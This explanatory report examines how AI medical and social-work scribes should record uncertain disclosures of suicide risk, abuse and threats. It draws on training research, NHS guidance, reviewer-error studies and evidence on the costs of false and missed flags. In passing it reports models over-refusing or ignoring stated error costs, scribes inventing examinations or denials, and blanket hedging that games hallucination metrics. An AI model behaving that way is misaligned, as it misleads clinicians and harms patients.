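Training a model to follow a stated target proved harder. Wu and colleagues put the target, t, in the prompt and applied a penalty of t/(1 − t) for errors, but the model did not adjust to the target and declined too many questions even at a target of zero. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, traced much of the failure to a detail of the training algorithm, which compares several answers to the same question and divides their scores by the spread within the group. If the group contains only right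 and wrong answers, the division cancels the size of the penalty, so an error counts the same at a target of 10% as at 90%.

He and colleagues removed the division and kept the largest penalties from dominating the training. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions their model declined rose from 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 68% to 81%. This was the first success with a single model, though 81% is below the 90% target. The model also responded to targets as low as 1% and 2%. The RLCR model they tested gave its confidence only in tenths, so its numbers could not distinguish a 1% claim from a 4% one.

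*Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a different training method. The method first finds the confidence threshold that keeps errors within a chosen tolerance, then rewards the model for placing right answers above that threshold and wrong ones below it.

### Letting the software decide

A model may give a sensible probability and then not act on it. Wang and colleagues told their models that a wrong answer carried a penalty of 0.1 to 100 points. Even at the highest penalties, the models answered almost every question. The results improved when the team ignored the models' choices and applied the penalty rule to the models' stated confidence.

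In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) gave models written descriptions of patients and asked for the probability that each one needed emergency care. They separately asked what the patient should do. Comparing the two answers showed how heavily each model weighed a missed emergency against an unnecessary trip to hospital. These weights varied widely between models when the prompt didn't specify how serious each kind of error was. They also changed with the amount of reasoning the models did.

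When the prompt said how bad each type of error was, the more capable models shifted their advice. Telling GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as a false alarm raised the share of emergencies it caught by roughly half, without more unnecessary referrals. Claude Fable 5 moved in the right direction, but by less than the prompt called for. Older open models are less dependable. In *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026), Llama-3.1-70B responded sensibly to one wording of this instruction, while other wordings pushed more patients into one risk category.

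An AI scribe without instructions on how to weigh false flags against missed ones still trades one off against the other, in a way that nobody chose and that could change with the next model update. It is probably safer to have the model estimate the probability of risk and let ordinary software apply the clinic's two thresholds, which the clinic can then see and change.

### Heavier penalties for grave claims

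No published study appears to have trained a summariser with separate penalties for fabricated and missed risk flags. *RadHiera* (Du, Yang and Li, 2025) came closest, with a model that writes reports on chest X-rays. Its reward gives each condition a weight, which is larger for dangerous conditions such as a collapsed lung. The model gains that weight if it correctly reports the condition, and loses the same amount if it either misses the condition or invents it. On one large set of X-rays, removing this part of the reward lowered the model's score for diagnostic accuracy from 0.394 to 0.368.

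The weight w makes dangerous conditions matter more in training, but it doesn't change how much evidence the model should require before reporting one. If a condition has probability p, the expected reward is w(2p − 1) for reporting it and −wp for leaving it out. Reporting is therefore better when p is above one third, whatever the value of w. To move that threshold, the reward would need different penalties for missing a condition and inventing one.

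Other projects also stop short of this. *Baichuan-M3* (2026) describes a medical model whose training concentrated penalties on core claims, so that the model could not lower its hallucination rate by adding true but trivial statements. *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026) reports about 48% fewer hallucinations than the same model produced without training, but the figure counts every hallucination equally. Such a count can hide differences in severity. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) found that models with the same accuracy could differ tenfold in how often they made catastrophic errors.

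A reward for risk statements would need a penalty for each combination of what the summary does and what is true, including a small one for every uncertainty mark. It would also need many conversations with disclosures, denials and retractions, and a correction for how rare these are in practice. The training algorithm would have to preserve the size of the penalties, or an invented suicide attempt could be penalized no more than a wrong date.

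The hardest part is the grader, the model that scores each draft during training, because it has to recognise missed disclosures and AI judges are poor at this. Fox and colleagues improved detection by having a model first list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note, but their best version identified only 37% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6% of complete ones. A grader that misses most omissions would usually fail to penalise a missed disclosure. Two models also rated how serious the missing details were, but they agreed little more than chance would predict, with a kappa of 0.18 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A different pair, given a written rubric, reached 0.66.

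### What developers ask of their models

In their published guidelines for model behavior, OpenAI and Anthropic both ask for honesty about uncertainty. The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, from May 2024, ranked a confident right answer best, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to acknowledge what it doesn't know and to avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has.

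These general principles don't specify how likely a disclosure must be before a scribe should include it in a note. OpenAI's ranking also suits risk statements badly, because it rates giving no answer as better than giving a hedged wrong one. In the worked example, a hedged false flag leads to one check, while silence about a real disclosure is counted as a hundred times worse.

### Hedging everything

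If a model isn't penalized for hedging, it may hedge every time. *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of the paper by Kalai and colleagues, defines hallucinations as cases where a model "confidently generates an answer that isn't true". By that definition, an AI scribe could write "possible suicidal ideation" in every note without the flag ever counting as a hallucination.

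Good calibration alone doesn't make a model's probabilities useful. If 1% of conversations contain a disclosure, a model that assigns 1% to every conversation is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the counsellor find the disclosures. A useful model must also give real disclosures higher probabilities than false ones, and a well-calibrated model can do this poorly. The RLCR model with a calibration error of only 0.03 gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one just 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

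Penalizing each mark during training reduces the incentive to hedge, and a clinic can track the share of marks its staff confirm. But if the model can't tell a hint from an ordinary remark, neither helps much, and the clinic has to choose between many useless marks and many missed disclosures.

### What readers take "possible" to mean

Readers can interpret the same hedge very differently. In his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*, the CIA analyst Sherman Kent described a 1951 intelligence report that had called a Soviet-led attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When he asked the colleagues who had approved that wording what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. If counsellors differ as much over "possible suicidal ideation", one will call the client that evening while another waits for the next appointment.

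The phrase "possible suicidal ideation" is also ambiguous about who is unsure and what they are unsure about. In a psychiatric note, it normally means that a clinician has assessed the patient and remains uncertain. From an AI scribe, it might mean that the audio was unclear, the patient's words were ambiguous or two drafts conflicted. A later reader would naturally assume that a clinician had made the judgement.

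A number would narrow the range of interpretations, but "12% probability of suicidal ideation" looks like a clinical risk score, and a reader could take it as the chance that the client will attempt suicide. Saying what is uncertain and what to do about it is better, because the counsellor then doesn't have to interpret a probability word. For the invented client, the mark could read: "Client said 'Some days I want it all to stop. Not like that.' Unclear what 'it' refers to. Ask about suicidal thoughts."

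The uncertainty marking also has to be kept in later summaries. Models often drop hedges when they summarise, so a "possible" in the middle of a sentence may be lost. A separate field set to "unconfirmed" would be harder for the next model to drop, provided the software passes the field on with the text.

### Suspicions that stay on file

Marking a claim as uncertain does more harm if the suspicion stays in a record for years. If each false suspicion left in the record does 3 units of harm on average, the range of probabilities in which marking is the best choice shrinks from 1–90% to about 4–86%. If a lasting suspicion of child abuse does nearly as much harm as falsely stating it as fact, the range almost disappears.

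As with the separate review list, nothing unresolved should therefore reach the signed record. The software could block sign-off until the counsellor has confirmed each marked claim, deleted it or replaced it with the client's words and a plan to ask about them. But a counsellor with six notes to finish before going home can delete every marked claim, including a real disclosure.

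## The case for leaving the risk judgement to the professional

A mark such as "possible suicidal ideation" still gives the counsellor a ready-made judgement to accept or reject. An AI scribe could instead record what the client said without judging the risk, and the counsellor would write whether the client seemed to be in danger.

This idea comes mainly from Roth and Ayers, who argue in a 2026 article in The Lancet Psychiatry that a scribe does three different jobs in a single note. It organises what the patient said into a history. It describes the patient's appearance, speech and thinking in a section called the mental status examination. It also produces a diagnosis and a plan. The note presents all three with the same authority.

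### What the software hears and what it infers

A reviewer can check most of the history against the recording. The mental status examination is harder to check, because psychiatrists rarely say their observations aloud. A physician examining a patient's abdomen may say that it is soft, and the scribe writes that down, but a psychiatrist who said that a patient smelled unwashed could damage the conversation. The software therefore has to infer such findings, usually from the transcript alone. A transcript can show wandering thoughts but not poor eye contact or the smell of alcohol.

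The plan may be partly transcribed and partly inferred. Many scribes take it from what the physician tells the patient at the end of the visit, then add reasoning the physician didn't state. Roth and Ayers cite an experiment in which researchers gave a medical language model a cancer case with too little information to determine the stage. When prompted directly, the model gave a definite stage every time.

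An error in one section of a note can make an error in another look right. Roth and Ayers imagine a patient with worsening depression whose physical signs would be obvious to a psychiatrist in the room. Because the patient's answers are coherent, the scribe records "normal psychomotor activity", meaning movement at an ordinary pace. It then writes an assessment that fits routine outpatient care. The psychiatrist may accept both statements because each supports the other.

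Cameras could supply some of the missing evidence. But a finding that software drew from video would still be an inference, in a part of the note where readers expect something a clinician saw. Roth and Ayers therefore want developers to add provenance labels, which show whether the software transcribed or inferred each piece of content, and what it based each inference on. Such labels could work like this for the invented client, if the draft also described the client's manner and level of risk:

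| Sentence in the draft | Provenance label | What the software should do |
|---|---|---|
| Client said, "Some days I want it all to stop. Not like that." | Transcribed, with speaker and time | Include it |
| Client appeared withdrawn | Inferred from short answers | Leave it to the counsellor, who saw the client |
| Client is at moderate risk of suicide | Inferred from the client's remark and short answers | Leave it to the counsellor |

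A label shows where a statement came from but doesn't show whether it is true. Roth and Ayers assume a perfect transcript, so a sentence that the speech recogniser transcribed incorrectly would still be labelled "transcribed".

### "Denies" and "does not endorse"

Verb choice matters a great deal in a statement about suicide. "Patient denies suicidal ideation" implies that the clinician asked directly and the patient said no. "Patient does not endorse suicidal ideation" shows that the clinician had the risk in mind, but not whether anyone asked. Roth and Ayers write that a psychiatrist may choose the second wording on purpose, for instance after assessing safety by other means. They add that this freedom applies only to the wording, and that a psychiatrist should not put off asking when safety is the overriding concern.

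Roth and Ayers expect an AI scribe to leave suicide out of the draft if nobody mentions it, because the software works from what people said. A clinician also documents what she considered, and she can add that to the draft only if she notices the omission.

Scribes can also make the opposite error. Two of the products that Fox and colleagues tested described physical examinations after telephone consultations. A scribe that fills gaps like this could also write "denies suicidal ideation" when nobody had asked. *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations*, a study based on participants' accounts, gives an example where the clinician did ask, and the scribe turned "could you hear any voices?" into "denied auditory hallucinations" without losing the meaning. Participants also described a scribe that recorded a patient's mood as "euphoric"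 when it was not.

### An empty field with the evidence beside it

Roth and Ayers advise developers not to let software fill in mental status fields that the recording cannot support. The software should hide those fields or flag them for the clinician to complete. It should also let clinicians write whole sections themselves, especially the assessment.

Applying this advice to risk statements leads to a fairly simple design. The scribe leaves the risk field empty and keeps its own conclusions about risk out of the rest of the note. It prompts the professional to record whether she asked about suicide, abuse or violence, how the client answered, and her own conclusion. It also lists passages that could be relevant to risk beside the field, giving the speaker and time for each but no clinical term.

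For the invented client, the list would contain "Some days I want it all to stop. Not like that. My brother tried it last year." The counsellor might write, "Did not ask directly about suicide. Client said brother 'tried it' last year. Will ask on Thursday." Her note is more useful to a colleague than "possible suicidal ideation" because it shows what she knows and what she plans to do.

Roth and Ayers suggest that clinicians record their observations and form their own impression before they read the draft, so that it does not become their starting point. A scribe could enforce this by showing the list only after the professional has written something, then letting her revise what she wrote.

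Clinicians might also judge risk better when they write the judgement themselves. Roth and Ayers argue that clinicians partly work out what they think by writing the note, and that reviewing a finished draft may not involve the same thinking. They call this an inference that has not been tested in AI-assisted psychiatry.

Browne Jacobson's *AI transcription in social work records* (2026) reports Andrew Reece of the British Association of Social Workers as saying that working on notes can be a chance to reflect on a case. The law firm replies that a social worker who writes notes in the evening, exhausted by a large caseload, is in a poor position to reflect. A survey of 350 social workers, cited in Research in Practice's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in case recording* (2025), supports this reply. Respondents spent 29 hours of an average 45-hour week on computer work or paperwork, and 32%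 had no time for reflective practice.

Patients may prefer to leave more of the judgement to people. Roth and Ayers cite a study at one site in which 63% of patients were comfortable with AI for routine notes, but only 30% with AI that supported a diagnosis.

### What current guidance requires at sign-off

Health authorities already make the professional responsible for the final text. NHS England, which oversees the health service in England, tells health and care staff to check the notes every time they use an AI scribe. Its guidance, *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, last edited in May 2026, says they must do so soon enough for "a meaningful review" and correct any inaccuracy before the text enters the record. It also advises staff to consider whether information about another person belongs in the record, which would apply to information about the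 client's brother.

The guidance has no separate rule for statements about suicide or abuse, though staff may decide not to use a scribe for highly sensitive conversations. It suggests telling patients that the service will delete the recording once the professional has checked the notes. If the professional misses an error, there may be no recording left to compare the note with.

Clinician review also affects how Britain regulates these products. In July 2026, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) confirmed that it would not regulate scribes as medical devices if they only transcribe and summarise conversations, draft letters or suggest clinical codes for a clinician to review. Products intended to support diagnosis or treatment, or to automate clinical actions, remain medical devices. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products*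 (2026), a joint letter with the MHRA, tells hospital boards to ensure that users review, validate and approve a scribe's output before relying on it for care. It also asks boards to consider risks including automation bias, the tendency to trust automated output too readily.

These rules could affect how a scribe prompts for missing information. Version 2 of NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* asked suppliers to reduce the chance that users would instruct a scribe to identify missing parts of a consultation, especially if the product was not a registered medical device. A message that the clinician forgot to ask about suicide might raise this concern, but a risk field that appears in every psychiatric note probably would not, because the software does not have to judge what is missing. NHS England published a third version of the guidance in July 2026.

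Australia's health safety commission also warned in its 2025 guidance that clinicians are susceptible to automation bias when they accept an AI scribe's output as accurate and complete (quoted in Medical Economics, 2026).

Guidance for social work can be less specific. The Research in Practice report, written for the Department for Education, repeats the British government's general principle of "clear lines of accountability across the AI life cycle", which leaves open how closely a social worker must read a draft. According to Browne Jacobson's summary of the Ada Lovelace Institute's study, social workers accept full responsibility for the tools but differ widely on how much oversight the tools need.

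### Whether reviewers catch the errors

These rules all rely on the person who signs to find the mistakes. *From authoring to editing*, a framework for training doctors to use scribes, points out that this works only if the reviewer is competent at the task and actually does the review. It also notes that studies of scribes in use have focused on time and workload, not on whether clinicians catch errors.

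In the closest experiment, Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary-care physicians in the Baltimore–Washington area 18 patient messages, each with an AI-written draft reply. Four drafts contained errors, and the researchers checked whether the physicians' edits removed them. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average. Each faulty draft was missed by at least 13 of the 20, and only one physician corrected all four. Yet 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

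Fox and colleagues report that the physicians in this experiment caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions and a similar share of the false statements. This doesn't support Roth and Ayers's suspicion that omissions are harder to notice, but the comparison is weak because there were only four faulty drafts.

If social workers also missed two-thirds of fabricated flags, four of the six a month in the earlier Scottish example would enter the council's records. Social workers may well do better, because they took part in the conversation that the scribe's draft describes, and an invented suicide attempt is more startling than most errors in a reply to a patient. Distorted flags are probably harder to catch. The hypothetical client's counsellor would remember hearing about someone's attempt, so "a previous attempt" could seem familiar enough to pass.

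Another experiment shows how strongly a suggested answer can influence experts. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Rating an image is a different task from checking a note, but the result supports letting professionals reach their own judgement before they see the software's.

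Human review can also work well. *For the record*, a review of research on these tools, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. A language model's errors may be harder to catch, however, because they tend to read smoothly, whereas misheard words often produce odd text such as "dirt yourself".

Reviewers vary widely in how well they spot missing text. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which 12 radiologists looked for omitted words that a reader could detect from the report alone. Individual radiologists caught between 42% and 92% of the omissions. A missing disclosure would be harder to find, because the rest of the note can make sense without it.

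Asking reviewers to look for omissions may help. In the pilot that Fox and colleagues describe in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians evaluated 356 AI-written notes with a survey that named four types of error, including accidental omissions. The physicians reported omissions in 18% of the notes. Nobody knows how many omissions they overlooked, but the survey at least prompted them to consider what was missing.

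In ordinary use, physicians seem to change little in AI-written notes. The Medical Economics commentary reports that they alter a median of 9% of the words and sign nearly one note in seven without edits. Some of those unedited notes were presumably correct. Careful checking takes time. *For the record* cites simulations in which clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft, which would be 90 minutes for 20 patients. Some British social workers spent only two minutes on a check.

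### More symptoms recorded, fewer patients treated

A good record of symptoms may not lead a clinician to act on them. In the study of annual check-ups mentioned earlier, *Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use*, Castro, McCoy and colleagues (2026) used notes from two Massachusetts hospital systems for visits between February 2023 and February 2025. They matched visits with an AI scribe to similar visits with a human scribe, visits without a scribe in the same period, and visits from before the scribes arrived. GPT-4o estimated the level of psychiatric symptoms in each note, and the AI-written notes scored higher in all six categories.

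Yet Psychiatric News reports that 14% of visits with an AI scribe included a depression diagnosis, an antidepressant prescription or a referral for mental health care, compared with 17% of visits with a human scribe or none. In Castro and colleagues' statistical model, the odds of any of these were 17% lower with an AI scribe than without a scribe in the same period (95% confidence interval 5% to 28% lower). Visits with a human scribe did not clearly differ from visits without one, so delegating the writing doesn't seem enough to explain the gap.

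Castro and colleagues suggest that automated notes could make clinicians less active, much as autopilot reduced pilots' proficiency. This would fit Roth and Ayers' concern about reviewing a draft instead of writing one. But the study was observational, so patients seen with an AI scribe may have differed from the others in ways the matching missed. The symptom scores also came from a language model, and the AI-written notes may simply have contained more detail.

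Fewer interventions do not necessarily mean worse care. Only 5% of the patients scored as having moderate or severe depression on a questionnaire. If that share was similar in every group, most of the 17% who received an intervention in the comparison visits scored below moderate depression. Castro and colleagues did not establish whether the patients' health differed afterwards, and their results cover psychiatric symptoms in general, not suicide risk.

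### Notes that people write themselves

Leaving the risk field to the professional makes more sense if professionals write better notes than AI scribes, as they did in one direct comparison. Reddy and colleagues had 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians write notes from recordings of five standardised primary-care visits. Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) reports that the human notes scored higher in every case. The largest gap was 23 points on a 50-point scale, according to epocrates' *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care* (2026).

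The conditions may have favoured the clinicians. They were writing for a study and probably took more care than they would at the end of a long day. The recordings were also difficult for software. According to NEJM Clinician, two visits included accented speech, one had background noise, and in another both speakers wore masks.

The rating scale also has a reliability problem. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier study in which pairs of ratings of the same 220 emergency-department notes had a correlation of only 0.07, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Random disagreement makes the size of the gap uncertain, though it would not consistently favour human notes.

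Human notes also lose and change information. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox and colleagues used language models to compare 98 clinician-written notes with transcripts of the same consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, with an average of 10.7 in the British notes and 7.1 in the American ones. Missing facts made up 56% of the discrepancies in the British notes. Some notes turned doubt into certainty, including one that recorded "I think you've got a little contusion" as a definite diagnosis.

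Fox and colleagues' other audit found an error in about a third of AI-written notes, but the two audits can't show whether human notes are worse, because they used different methods and no person confirmed the discrepancies in the clinicians' notes. The scribe vendor's study mentioned earlier is a fairer comparison. Its reviewers applied one test to notes on the same visits and found hallucinations more often in the AI-written ones. However, that result covers only one kind of error, and none of these comparisons scores statements about risk separately.

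### When the field stays blank

A busy professional may not fill in a blank risk field. The software can block sign-off until she completes it, but she may then type "denies suicidal ideation" out of habit. A later reader would have little reason to doubt a denial that a clinician wrote herself.

Whether an empty field loses fewer disclosures than an AI-written draft depends on how often professionals leave disclosures out when they fill in the field themselves. Suppose a scribe that drafts the risk section omits 12 of every 100 disclosures, and reviewers notice a third of the gaps, roughly the rate in Biro and colleagues' experiment. Eight disclosures would still be missing, so the empty field does better only if professionals who see the prompt and the passages leave out fewer than eight. The case for the empty field is stronger for fabricated flags, because software that writes no statements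 about risk cannot invent one, although a professional can still misremember who said what.

Prompts might reduce the number of blank fields. Participants in the study of psychiatric consultations saw prompts about missed risk assessments as a possible safety net, but they also worried that AI summaries could influence a clinician's reasoning. These opinions don't show how many more assessments clinicians would complete with prompts.

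A prompt also has to suit the setting. In psychiatry or child protection, professionals need to consider risk in nearly every conversation, so a permanent field makes sense. In a clinic that mostly treats sprained ankles, staff would soon learn to dismiss it. The software could show the field only after a worrying remark, but then somebody again has to set a threshold for how worrying the remark must be.

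The software also needs a threshold for choosing which passages to list. If it overlooks a child's remark about "the secret game", the social worker may see an empty list and conclude that the child disclosed nothing. She would be less likely to conclude this if the screen displayed a warning that the software can miss disclosures and prompted her to enter what she remembered before showing her the list.

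## What a false flag and a missed one cost

Most of the worked examples so far are based on the assumption that a missed disclosure is ten times as harmful as a false flag. Much of the disagreement between the four views is about what this ratio should be. Someone who thinks a missed disclosure is a hundred times as harmful will want every hint in the draft, while someone who thinks the two errors are about equally harmful will want firm evidence before the scribe writes anything.

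Who gets hurt depends on the claim:

| Claim | What a false flag can lead to | What a missed flag can lead to |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | Police check on the client, or a hospital admits the client by force | The client gets no help and may attempt suicide |
| Child abuse | An agency investigates the parents and may separate them from the child | The child stays with someone who is hurting them |
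| Threat to others | Police question or detain the client | The intended victim gets no warning |

A false or missed flag for self-harm mostly harms the client. With abuse and threats, a clinic has to weigh harm to one person against harm to another, and it can't do that from evidence alone. Many errors do no lasting damage because the counsellor deletes the false flag, or remembers the disclosure that the summary missed and acts on it.

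### Involuntary admission to hospital

The best evidence on what a flag for self-harm or violence can lead to comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. *A Danger to Self and Others* (Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy, 2025) describes the process there. A relative or neighbour who fears someone is dangerous calls a public hotline, and an official decides whether the account justifies an evaluation. Officials approve 84% of calls. Police then take the person to an emergency department, where a physician can order up to five days in a psychiatric ward. Physicians did so in 78% of the 16,630 first-time evaluations in the study.

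Either check could stop a false flag. The official may turn down a caller who did not personally see the behaviour or hear the words, which would rule out someone who had only read a note. But physicians and police can send a person for evaluation without asking the official, so a doctor who trusted a false entry could skip that check. The emergency physician, who talks to the referring party as well as the patient, would then hear the false claim from a colleague.

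Physicians presumably admit the patients they worry about most, so comparing admitted patients with released ones would be misleading. Emanuel and colleagues instead used the way emergency departments assign cases. Each physician takes the next urgent patient on the list, so chance largely decides who evaluates whom. Physicians' admission rates vary widely, from 64% at the 5th percentile to 93% at the 95th. If similar patients on the same kind of shift do worse when they happen to see a physician who admits more readily, admission is the likely cause. The method measures the effect on patients whom some physicians would admit and others would release, an estimated 43% of the sample.

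Without admission, about 1.1% of these borderline patients would have died by suicide or overdose within three months. Admission raised that figure by 1.0 percentage point. It also raised the share charged with a violent crime, which was 3.3% without admission, by 2.6 points.

The most likely explanation is that admission disrupted people's lives. Earnings fell by $1,128, or 19%, in the following quarter. Among people who had not used a homeless shelter in the previous year, shelter use rose by 1.5 percentage points in the next month. Admission did not noticeably change how much outpatient care patients received.

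The study can't show what admission does for people whom every physician would admit, and admission may well save some of them. Allegheny County admits an unusually high share of the people it evaluates, perhaps partly because a man with a history of involuntary admission shot nine people at a Pittsburgh psychiatric hospital in 2012, killing two. Where physicians admit fewer people, the borderline patients may be more ill and gain more from a hospital stay. The results also depend on the assumption that the emergency physician affected patients only through the decision to admit, which nobody can test directly. Emanuel and colleagues call their findings preliminary.

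These patients' flags were also not fabricated. In most cases somebody had seen or heard something alarming. A client whose file records an invented suicide attempt would benefit less from a stay in a psychiatric ward and could lose just as much by it, though an emergency physician might also be quicker to send that client home.

### How little suicidal thoughts predict

Most people who have suicidal thoughts do not die by suicide, so when a summary misses a disclosure of such thoughts, the person usually does not go on to die that way. McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues (2019), in *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide*, pooled 71 studies and found that about 1.7% of people who had expressed suicidal thoughts later died by suicide. Only 41% of the people who died by suicide had expressed such thoughts when the studies assessed them. Neither a recorded disclosure nor a recorded denial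 is therefore a strong guide to whether someone will die by suicide.

Statistical models that combine many risk factors have the same difficulty. In *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths*, Belsher, Smolenski and colleagues (2019) reviewed 64 models from 17 studies covering more than 14 million people. Most models had an overall accuracy of 80% or more, but in most of them, no more than 1% of the people flagged as high-risk went on to die by suicide.

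As with rare disclosures, most flags are false because the base rate is low. If 20 in 100,000 people die by suicide in a year, a model that correctly classifies 80% of those people and 80% of everyone else flags 16 people who will die and about 20,000 who won't.

Disclosures still matter despite these figures, because a client who thinks about suicide is usually suffering and may attempt it without dying. Kessler, Bossarte and colleagues (2020), in *Suicide prediction models*, argue that a prediction should be judged by its net benefit, meaning the good weighed against the harm of a particular decision based on it. By that test, a 1% chance of death could easily justify a conversation but might not justify locking someone in a ward.

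### What a missed disclosure loses

The harm from a missed flag is the difference between what happened and what would have happened if someone had read it. ED-SAFE, a large American study, gives some idea of that difference for suicide. Miller, Camargo and colleagues (2017) followed 1,376 emergency patients with recent suicidal thoughts or a recent attempt, in eight hospitals, across three phases. The hospitals first gave their usual care, then screened every patient for suicide risk, and then added a further assessment, a safety plan and a year of follow-up phone calls.

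About 23% of the patients in the first phase attempted suicide within a year, compared with 22% in the second and 18% in the third. Screening alone made no clear difference, but screening with follow-up was associated with about five fewer attempts per 100 patients. The hospitals did not assign patients to phases at random, so other changes over time could explain part of the drop.

If those results carry over to AI scribes, the value of a flag depends mostly on what the clinic does next. Missing a disclosure does a lot of harm if it would have led to a safety plan and a year of phone calls, but very little if it would have sat unread in a file. If the clinic would have forced a borderline patient into hospital in Allegheny County, missing the disclosure might on average have helped the patient.

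Threats raise the same problem. In the California case about Tatiana Tarasoff, a therapist recognised the danger a patient posed to her and asked the campus police to detain him. The police held him briefly and let him go because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff. The university's staff had noticed the disclosure, but their response did not protect her.

### Child protection inquiries

Child protection agencies receive far more referrals than they confirm. According to Child Welfare Monitor's *Child Maltreatment 2024*, American agencies received 4.365 million referrals in the 2024 fiscal year and responded to about 2.06 million of them with an investigation or an alternative. They identified 532,228 children as victims. One referral can cover several children, so these figures do not give the share of referrals that were confirmed. An unconfirmed allegation may also be true.

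English councils received almost 633,000 referrals in the year to March 2025. According to the Department for Education's *Children in need* (2025), 37% ended without further action or with a finding that the child was not in need. The median assessment took 33 working days, so a family with a mistaken referral could wait more than six weeks for an answer. Councils open a more serious inquiry, under section 47 of the Children Act 1989, when they suspect that a child is suffering or likely to suffer significant harm. Social Work Today reports that 31% of these inquiries led to a child protection conference, down from nearly half in 2013.

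Even a short investigation can be frightening. *Pete Buttigieg's Darkest Hours Reveal a Hidden Reality of Child Welfare Investigations*, by Children's Rights, recounts how police and a child protection worker told Buttigieg, a former US transportation secretary, that he could not be alone with his children while they investigated an allegation, which proved unfounded. His four-year-old twins spent the night with their grandparents and came home the next day.

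Some parents suffer for years after an allegation of abuse. *Parents' experiences of seeking health care* describes parents who had faced allegations of shaking a baby. Several reported flashbacks, two families removed their doorbells because they feared that officials would come, and all were afraid to seek health care for their children. Shaking a baby is among the gravest accusations a parent can face, so a milder false flag would probably do less harm. Children may cope with investigations better than adults expect. Studies cited in *Child protective services involvement and exclusionary school discipline* suggest that children show little distress when investigations follow best practice, though the paper also warns that invasive questions and the threat of removal can harm them.

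Investigations also help some children who were not obviously in danger. In some child protection systems, referrals above a threshold are investigated by default. *Child Maltreatment Investigations and Family Well-being* (Rittenhouse, Simon and Lacey, 2025) compared children just above such a threshold with children just below it, who should be similar in other ways. Those just above it had fewer injuries and more preventive health care in the next two months. Investigation also made parents more likely to go to jail.

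Parents can also benefit from intervention. In *Effects of the Child Protection System on Parents*, Grimon (2026) used differences in how readily investigators intervene to estimate the effects of intervention. It increased mothers' use of mental health and addiction treatment for a year and did not change their earnings. But intervention in borderline cases could also keep families involved with social services for years.

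The evidence on child protection therefore looks more favourable to flagging than the evidence on involuntary admission, but it still concerns referrals that had some basis. If an AI scribe invents a disclosure of abuse in an ordinary family, there is no violence for the inquiry to stop, although it may uncover other problems. Either way, the family suffers stress and a loss of trust.

Failing to act on a real sign can be disastrous. The Administration for Children and Families' *Child Maltreatment* (2025) estimates that 2,000 American children died from abuse or neglect in the 2023 fiscal year. According to *Better Together?* (2025), most children whom agencies confirmed as victims for the first time had been the subject of an earlier report that nobody investigated. Riley and Mangual write in *The Radical Push to Dismantle Child Protective Services*, a paper from a conservative think tank,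 that child welfare agencies or police already knew the family in most cases where a child died.

Someone had already raised concerns in many of these cases, so more flags alone would not have been enough. But a second or third report often persuades an agency to investigate, and it can't do that if the scribe leaves it out.

### False flags that silence people

False flags may also cause missed ones, because people hide their problems when they expect the response to harm them. In *Saying 'I'm not okay' is extremely risky*, a study of queer parents after a birth, many described hiding anxiety or depression from health workers because they feared losing their children. The review *Understanding Barriers to Disclosure of and Treatment for Substance Use During Pregnancy* found the same fear in 14 studies of pregnant women who used drugs or alcohol. One woman avoided all prenatal care after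 hearing that a positive cannabis test would bring in child protection.

These people feared the consequences of true disclosures, and none of the studies concerned AI scribes. But a client who reads her notes and finds an invented confession of abuse has a stronger reason to keep quiet. If she tells other parents, they may keep quiet too. A clinic that counts only the harm to that client will underestimate the total harm, because what people later decide not to disclose will never appear in a transcript.

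### Errors that stay in the record

A false flag that is missed at sign-off can affect care for years. In *Do Words Matter?* (Goddu, O'Conor and colleagues, 2018), 413 medical students and residents read one of two notes about the same invented patient, a 28-year-old man with sickle cell disease. One note used neutral language and the other cast doubt on him. Those who read the second note had more negative attitudes towards the man and chose to treat his pain less aggressively.

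The experiment tested tone, but a summary that wrongly records a suicide attempt states a false fact in neutral language. A later doctor who reads it might take more care over the patient's safety, or might wrongly put chest pain down to anxiety.

Copying spreads the entry further. In *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (2022), Steinkamp and colleagues analysed more than 100 million notes from one American health system and found that half of the text duplicated earlier text about the same patient. Nearly half of the duplicated text came from a different author. A claim that appears in six notes by four clinicians looks well established, even if all six come from one bad draft.

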